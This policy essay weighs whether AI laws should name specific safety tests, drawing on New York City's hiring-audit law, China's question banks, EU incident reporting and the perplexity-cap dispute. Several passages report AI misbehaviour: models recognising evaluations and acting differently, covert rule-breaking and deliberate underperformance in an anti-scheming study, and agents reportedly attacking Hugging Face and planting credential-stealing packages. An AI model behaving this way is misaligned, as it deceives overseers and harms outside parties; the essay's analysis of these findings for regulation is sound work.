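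Customers may also insist that small suppliers prove their models are safe. A bank that buys an AI model from a start-up might demand test results even though no law requires them, much as some websites may have chosen Google because it looked safer under the GDPR. A cheap test named in law would help the start-up, because every customer would recognise the result and the start-up wouldn't have to negotiate its testing with each of them. An expensive named test would hurt small suppliers, because customers could start to require it from companies that legislators had deliberately exempted. Nobody seems to have measured how common these demands are in AI, so this is still a guess.

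### Who would choose the test?

The other complaint about open-ended duties is that large companies define what counts as adequate. When a law refers to the "state of the art", officials will look at what the leading developers do, and so will courts in a negligence suit. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* advises developers that setting up clear risk-assessment protocols "helps shape evolving industry risk standards". That will be easier for a company with a hundred evaluation researchers than for one with three.

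Large developers also influenced the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Anthropic had published its own proposal to legislators for a transparency law. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed this after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and later dropped it. A large developer that had already published a safety framework had little new to do under the final laws, while a company that later crosses the revenue threshold has to write one from scratch.

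This influence over industry norms didn't protect the biggest companies once a regulator enforced the law. When European regulators were slow to enforce the GDPR, websites and advertisers developed their own practices, such as making it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it. Johnson and colleagues note that the French regulator eventually rejected some of these practices with cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

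Naming a test in law wouldn't keep large companies out of the process either. Legislators who wanted a biology test would probably start with existing ones, and large developers have paid for several of those. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Latest from the FMF* lists three projects the forum has supported: the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses; a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats; and a large laboratory trial with novices.

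Industry funding doesn't make a test lenient. The nonprofit SecureBio built the virology test, and METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The result was uncomfortable for OpenAI, one of the forum's founders. Large companies concerned about competitors would gain more from a hard, expensive test than from an easy one. They could afford a $5 million trial every year, and they might reasonably say that it gives better evidence than a $200,000 benchmark. Small developers would find it difficult to argue against the trial without appearing to oppose safety.

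When a legislature or agency proposes a named test, a small developer can read it, estimate what it would cost and object before it becomes law. Under an open-ended duty to follow the "state of the art", a few large laboratories can shift the standard by changing how they test their own models, and nobody consults the small developer. But taking part in a consultation is also a fixed cost. If officials revise the test twice a year, a large company can assign staff to every revision, while a small one may not have enough people to run the current test and comment on the next.

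## Do named tests make enforcement easier?

Regulators are short of people too. If a law requires developers to run Protocol C-1 before release, an official with no background in machine learning can ask for the record and check that the developer used the right version, attempted all 40 tasks and finished before the release date. If the law requires "adequate" testing, the regulator will probably have to hire an expert to decide whether some other set of tasks was good enough.

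A set test also gives officials less discretion. An official who judges adequacy can be too lenient with a company, by mistake or under pressure, and outsiders will struggle to tell. With a set test, a journalist or a competitor can often see whether the company complied and whether the regulator noticed any failure. But officials also have less power over a developer that follows the protocol in bad faith.

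But before checking a test, an enforcer has to know which companies the law covers and get their records. If it finds a violation, it needs a penalty large enough to matter. New York City and China have both specified tests for AI systems, but their regimes work differently, largely because of differences in how they identify covered companies, get records and penalize violations.

### New York City's impact ratio

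New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

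The statute requires the audit to test for "disparate impact" by sex, race and ethnicity, without saying how. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied the calculation in rules it adopted in April 2023, and began enforcement that July. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

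impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

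Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 names a test protocol but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with it by publishing that number, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

This kind of test is easy to check. The rules include a worked example with about 2,600 applicants, and it contains an error that anyone can find by addition, without access to the software. In one table, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.97. Another table also divides applicants by sex, and shows the tool selecting 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women. The total is 172 of 395, which would give a ratio of 0.84. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for 32 extra selections, so at least one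 of the tables must be wrong.

### Who decides whether the law applies?

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied whether employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students covered 391 employers, many of which had hired Cornell graduates. Only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

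Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two employers use the same software to help decide whom to interview. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and a work sample and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the recruiter's opinion 40%. The law covers only the first employer, although the software may be equally biased in both cases. Outsiders can't see the weights, and an employer can fairly easily change them, or at least change how it describes them.

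Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several clients of one lawyer reasoned similarly and put their audits aside after the final rules clarified how much influence a tool must have before the duty applies.

Some of these employers were surely right. Others may not use such tools at all, or may have sent notices by email that the students couldn't see. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that no one can tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law. They would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result.

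Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a full year. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost is less than $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 would give federal regulators and rejected applicants' lawyers evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more.

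The published results fit this explanation. Nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The evidence is indirect, because employers with fairer tools may also have been more willing to commission audits.

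### Errors in the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked more closely at what employers and vendors had published. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports from between July 2023 and early November 2024, which contained 116 audits.

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the city's formula, which divides every group's rate by the highest rate. It happened mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules let an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the tool selects 60% of a small group, and the auditor still reports that group but compares it with a larger one at 50%, the small group's ratio is 1.2. So even with a one-line formula, auditors could produce results that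 weren't comparable.

Missing data caused more trouble. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1. For the audits that gave enough information, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. On the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

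The rules require auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but don't limit the number. They also allow artificial "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. An official working through a checklist might accept that audit because it has the right tables and ratios. It takes some expertise to notice that the scores have nothing to do with the tool.

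Other failures were much easier to see. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. A tool also needs a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

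### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the department had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

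These were not all matters of arithmetic. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the independence of the auditor, the quality of the data and the method, and how the employer had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Naming a test can't fix the department's apparent failure to use the expertise available to it.

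The choice of companies was an even bigger problem. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department therefore checked employers that had already done at least part of what the law required and missed those that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints from the public to find the others. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might not have helped much, because a job seeker who never received the required notice has little reason to suspect that software made the decision.

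Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it does allow proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading looks better, because the law's enforcement section doesn't mention complaints and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the head of the department can issue subpoenas. The department's own explanation for not investigating proactively was a lack of resources. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but these would have been hard to detect without checking employers that hadn't published audit results.

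The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews and more help from the technology office. It rejected the proposal to look for violations that nobody had complained about, and it declined to investigate all of the 17 potential violations. Enforcement may become stricter anyway. WilmerHale reports that the city has since expanded the department's budget and staff and created a research and analytics division. The larger staff could check more audits and demand more records, but employers could still argue that their tools fall outside the definition.

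### China's question banks

China handles coverage and access differently, by requiring companies to approach the regulator. Under Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A document called TC260-003 gives the requirements for this assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards.

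TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) came from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It requires providers to write banks of test questions, put samples of them to the model and count the results. It also sets pass marks for the data used in training:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
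| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An item or answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. A model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. A model that refuses everything could pass the second-to-last test, but it would fail the last one, which allows no more than 15 refusals in 300 questions.

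The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, made the document a national technical standard from November 1, 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, lists the same question samples and pass marks for it. The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But providers need the regulator to accept their registration, so in practice they have little choice about following the standard.

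These figures are exact, but each company writes its own questions. The technical standard sets the number of questions and the risks they must cover, but leaves their difficulty largely to the provider. Two companies that both report 92% may have used very different tests. This is roughly as if Protocol C-1 required 40 hacking tasks and a maximum score of 10, but let each developer supply its own tasks.

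Officials also test the models themselves, rather than relying only on the company's numbers. In July 2024, the *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* that the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, was putting long lists of questions to companies' models. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies for advice and made some guesses, and the model passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is a single anonymous account from before the national technical standard, but it suggests that published pass marks give a company little certainty if the regulator can also apply its own tests.

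According to the same report, companies prepared by removing problematic material from their training data and building databases of sensitive keywords, which they had to keep up to date. Keyword filters are an easy way to improve a refusal score because they can block a question before the model answers it, without changing what the model can do.

The 31 risks are mostly kinds of content, such as incitement to subversion, pornography, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. TC260-003 also tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including malware, biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but it sets no sample or pass mark for these. A bank of questions for a chatbot can't measure what a model could do with tools and repeated attempts.

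It is hard to know how well China's system works, because providers don't have to publish their assessments, so nobody outside the government can repeat what Gerchick and colleagues did for New York. New York made its results public but had no reliable way to find out who had to provide them. China's regulator can keep a service off the market until it receives the results, but it could do much the same with a less precise test.

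### Unreported incidents in the EU

The European Union's reporting duties are a useful comparison because they are loosely worded and also depend on companies to recognise when they apply. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the definition of a serious incident doesn't suit these models. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

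The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't fit this list well. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects in this part of the act. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that extend the duty to "serious cybersecurity breaches", and the EU's code of practice for model providers does the same, but neither binds a court. It is also unclear how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one mainly responsible for the attack.

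OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office anyway. But it didn't report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

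That is plausible, though a company may also stay silent because a report would be embarrassing or because its staff don't recognise an incident as serious. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack despite the unclear definition, but the same definition gives a company that would rather not report a credible legal argument for staying silent. The AI Office could dispute that argument, but only if it learned about the incident from somebody else.

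The Institute's proposal for California resembles naming a test. SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents, but three of its four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or, in one case, after enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can't judge with confidence. The Institute would instead have developers report a list of observable events, whether or not harm followed. These include the theft of an unreleased model's parameters, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and a model getting around its developer's controls.

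With a list like that, officials would only have to show that a model left its test environment, not how much risk this created. But a developer that doesn't monitor its models will observe very few events, so the precise list depends on other parts of the proposal. The Institute adds a duty to maintain "reasonable" procedures for detecting incidents, which is as open-ended as a duty to test adequately. It also recommends letting the state demand records and testimony and examine the systems involved with help from outside experts.

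### Checking a test on a frontier model

A named test would make the simplest violation easy to prove, because nobody needs an expert to show that a developer never ran Protocol C-1. It would also make a careless regulator easier to catch. In New York, the Comptroller exposed the department's careless enforcement by comparing its findings with a fixed list of requirements. If the law had asked for "adequate" bias testing, the department could have defended all but its worst decisions as matters of judgment.

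Coverage should be less of a problem for frontier AI than for hiring software. Only a few companies train such models, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't depend on how anyone weighs a score. But outsiders often can't measure the compute. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model was above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It proposes that developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of the compute used to train them.

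The evidence needed to check a result would be harder to get. Anyone can recompute an impact ratio from a table of applicants and selections, but to check a score of eight out of 40, an official would need the logs of every attempt, the exact version of the model, and details of the prompts, tools and further training. Repeating the test would be more convincing and needn't take much computing. But the developer would have to give the regulator a version of the model without its safeguards, perhaps before release, and the regulator would have to keep it secure.

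Some of the staff would also need technical skill, because a developer could follow every line of the protocol and still get a low score by choosing clumsy prompts, much as the auditor with the random numbers filled in every table. Recognising this is easier than designing hacking tests from scratch, so a regulator would need fewer experts if the law named a test. New York's department shows what can happen when a regulator treats the remaining work as clerical.

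Lawmakers choose the size of the penalty separately from whether to name a test. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than an hour. Suppose that naming a test raised the chance of proving a violation from 20% to 80%. The expected fine for one violation would rise from $200,000 to $800,000, and the company might still prefer to skip the test if running it would delay a major release by a week. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for the same company. Even a 20% chance of that fine would make the expected fine $60 million.

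## How much does passing a named test say about risk?

An official who has checked that a developer ran Protocol C-1 properly, and that its model solved eight of the 40 hacking tasks, still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. To judge risk from that score, the official has to assume that the model couldn't have solved many more tasks with better prompts or more attempts, that a model that fails these tasks couldn't help much with a real attack, and that any remaining harm is small enough to accept. Critics who say named tests give false precision think all three assumptions are shaky, and that lawmakers who set a pass mark treat them as settled.

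Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions needed to infer from a passed test that a model poses little risk. Evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Any model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the test tasks, or it could fail those tasks and still cause the harm another way. And evaluators must have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because experts know roughly how attackers work. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human had considered.

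### Chance

Some uncertainty comes from testing only a sample. Suppose a developer gives a model 300 requests for dangerous help, as many as China's refusal test uses, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the perfect result is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

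The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 requests are 60 requests, each worded five ways, and the model treats all the wordings alike, the developer has run only 60 trials and the limit rises to about 5%. Attackers also don't pick their requests at random, since someone who finds wording that works will use it again and tell other people.

Chance causes a different problem near a pass mark. Suppose a law requires a score of 96% on a test of 500 items, and a model's true pass rate is exactly 96%. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500), or about 0.88 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points either way. The model will fail roughly half the time. (The exact figure is 44%, because a score of exactly 96% is a pass.) Slightly better and worse models don't reliably get the right result either:

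| True pass rate | Chance of passing in one try | Chance of passing at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18% | 45% |
| 96% | 56% | 91% |
| 97% | 92% | Over 99% |

A law with a pass mark therefore has to limit the number of tries across all near-identical versions of a model. Developers do test many versions when a score matters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a popular public ranking of chatbots before it released Llama 4. If a developer had 27 variants, each with a true pass rate of 95%, at least one would almost certainly pass.

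These are the easiest problems to fix. Four times as many questions would halve the margin of error, and drafters could require developers to report every attempt. But evaluators often neglect the statistics. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

### Weak elicitation and leaked questions

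A larger sample doesn't help if the evaluator's setup keeps the model from performing well. In early 2024, a team from Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks at about high-school level. That December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using ordinary prompting, software tools and repeated attempts. The two teams used different models, which explains part of the gap. But an official who saw only the lower score couldn't have told how much of it was due to the model and how much to the setup.

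A law could require developers to use the maximum effort, but it isn't obvious what that means. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that accuracy fell in most of its comparisons when models were made to reason for longer.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of a software bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76% on a well-known benchmark but only 53% on software projects outside it. The difference suggests that the models had memorized some of the answers, although their training data may also have covered the more famous projects more thoroughly.

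The effect of a leak depends on the kind of test. On a hacking test, leaked answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. On a test of refusals, a model trained on the leaked questions will refuse those but may still answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is. Keeping the questions secret reduces both errors, but it also removes some of the certainty that naming a test is supposed to provide, because a developer could know the format and scoring without knowing whether its model would pass.

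### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better during a test than in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

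Recognising a test only matters if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or doing a task badly on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove such remarks, covert actions became more common, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Although the 0.4% figure is precise, nobody knows how well it predicts the rate in ordinary use.

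Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar because engineers had programmed them to. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set driving pattern. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, and turned the pollution controls up. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, and the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

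Opponents of named tests can fairly point out that the cars passed for years. But the fixed limit gave the West Virginia researchers something to compare their readings with. The law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken the pollution controls in normal driving, so passing the laboratory test was no defence. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

A similar ban could deter an AI developer from programming a model to behave differently in tests. It would do less about a model that learns to do this without anyone intending it. To detect that, regulators would need an equivalent of the road test, such as checking how the model behaves in real use. But attackers' use of a model is much harder to observe than a car's exhaust.

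### From ability to harm

If the score does measure how well a model solves the 40 tasks, the main difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why validity is harder to establish for general-purpose models than for software with one job. An evaluator can test a hiring tool on the kind of decision it will make, with the kind of data it will receive, so New York City's impact ratio at least concerns the outcome the law is about. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators test broad abilities. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

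Biology provides the best evidence on how wide that gap can be. The o3 model did better than most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, which seems to suggest that it could turn a novice into a fairly capable laboratory worker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the results of an Active Site trial that tested this directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. The five tasks together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

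Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and this just missed the usual threshold for significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

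If a law had named only a virology quiz, the results would have greatly overstated how much these models helped novices. Relying only on this trial could have led officials to underestimate that help, because about nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and couldn't show how much they would help a trained biologist. Model ability and real-world assistance are separate quantities, so a law meant to cover both needs to require a measurement of each.

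Even a perfect measurement of harm would not settle how much harm to accept. In a million uses, 10,000 failures may be tolerable if each is a rude answer, but ten may be too many if each gives usable help with a weapon. The acceptable level also depends on how many people use the model, what safeguards surround it and what benefits it brings, none of which is included in a test score. Setting that level is a political decision, although a pass mark such as ten tasks out of 40 can make it look technical.

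### Rules that rely on a proxy

Lawyers faced this problem before AI. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock examine legal rules that use an easily measured proxy for what the lawmaker cares about. They call a rule misspecified when the proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI research, where a well-known experiment rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles, kept hitting the same bonus targets, and never finished the race.

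A rule can be overinclusive, forbidding conduct that the lawmaker had no reason to forbid, or underinclusive, allowing conduct that the lawmaker wanted to stop. A pass mark on Protocol C-1 could be both. It might block a model that solves 12 textbook tasks but can't navigate a real company's network, and clear a model that solves only eight but excels at impersonating hospital staff.

Historical examples suggest that detailed technical wording can leave gaps in a law. In 1992 Congress passed an elaborate law on digital home recording because it expected digital tape recorders to become common. Its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives, so when record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the law didn't cover the device. The law was obsolete within six years. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the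 Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit.

But general wording doesn't avoid the problem. Winter and Bullock also include the US law against accessing a computer "without authorization", a phrase so broad that, read literally, it criminalizes anyone who shares a password in violation of a website's terms. They also accept that an imperfect proxy can be worth using despite its errors, as with a speed limit, which forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving.

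Speed limits work partly because the relation between speed and danger hardly changes. But the relation between a model's score on a hacking test and the danger it poses can change within a year, as models gain new abilities and defenders fix old flaws.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue over a proxy of their own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of writing and code. The model gives a probability, p, to each piece of text that actually comes next, and

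perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Models reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks, which makes them useless, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress as many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss can also reveal changes in the pace of progress. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on code it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times faster after that.

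On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested perplexity as a shared measure for limits on how capable AI may become. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They proposed an agreement between companies, but a law with a perplexity limit would face the same objections.

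On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed Limit Idea* (2026), reports his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on ability, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

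Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov, in a footnote in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can still be extremely capable. A much smaller change would be enough. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one piece of text in every thousand, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.02. If OpenAI's figures use the usual scale, that rise would cancel nearly a year of its progress at the pace before 2026.

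He also thinks limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to ifeng, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous as well as failing to measure danger, which is a more serious objection than false precision.

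Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and modelled how their scores on an index of ability depended on perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. On these figures, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That slowdown might be worthwhile, but lawmakers could not claim that the cap held ability at a fixed level, because scores would still rise by several points within a year. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers would have a strong reason to put more work into later training if perplexity were capped.

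Comparing companies may be easier than critics expect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Ivanov corrected for the division of text and found that using web pages, code or a mixture made little difference. It is harder to answer Mowshowitz's other point, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look much alike on OpenAI's graph even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable.

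A model's loss doesn't make its score on another test easy to predict either. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model's general skill at predicting text improves smoothly with scale, but its score on a multiple-choice question also depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong answers listed, and that probability changes much less regularly.

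Kaplan would keep perplexity and add other measures: a model's ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are much harder to define, so drafters would lose much of the exactness that made perplexity attractive.

ifeng reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Unless those laws count computing that Anthropic's figure leaves out, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside their definitions of a frontier model, and training compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability, roughly as Winter and Bullock describe.

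### What defenders of named tests can answer

Most of these failures can arise whoever chooses the test. A developer that selects its own evaluations under an open-ended duty faces the same weak elicitation, leaked questions and models that recognise tests, and it can also pick the evaluation that suits it. Barnett and Thiergart's criticism applies to all safety claims that rest on evaluations, and they want developers to publish and justify their assumptions whoever designed the test. False reassurance is also a risk when the law names no test. Newsom made that complaint about SB 1047, which left the choice of test to developers.

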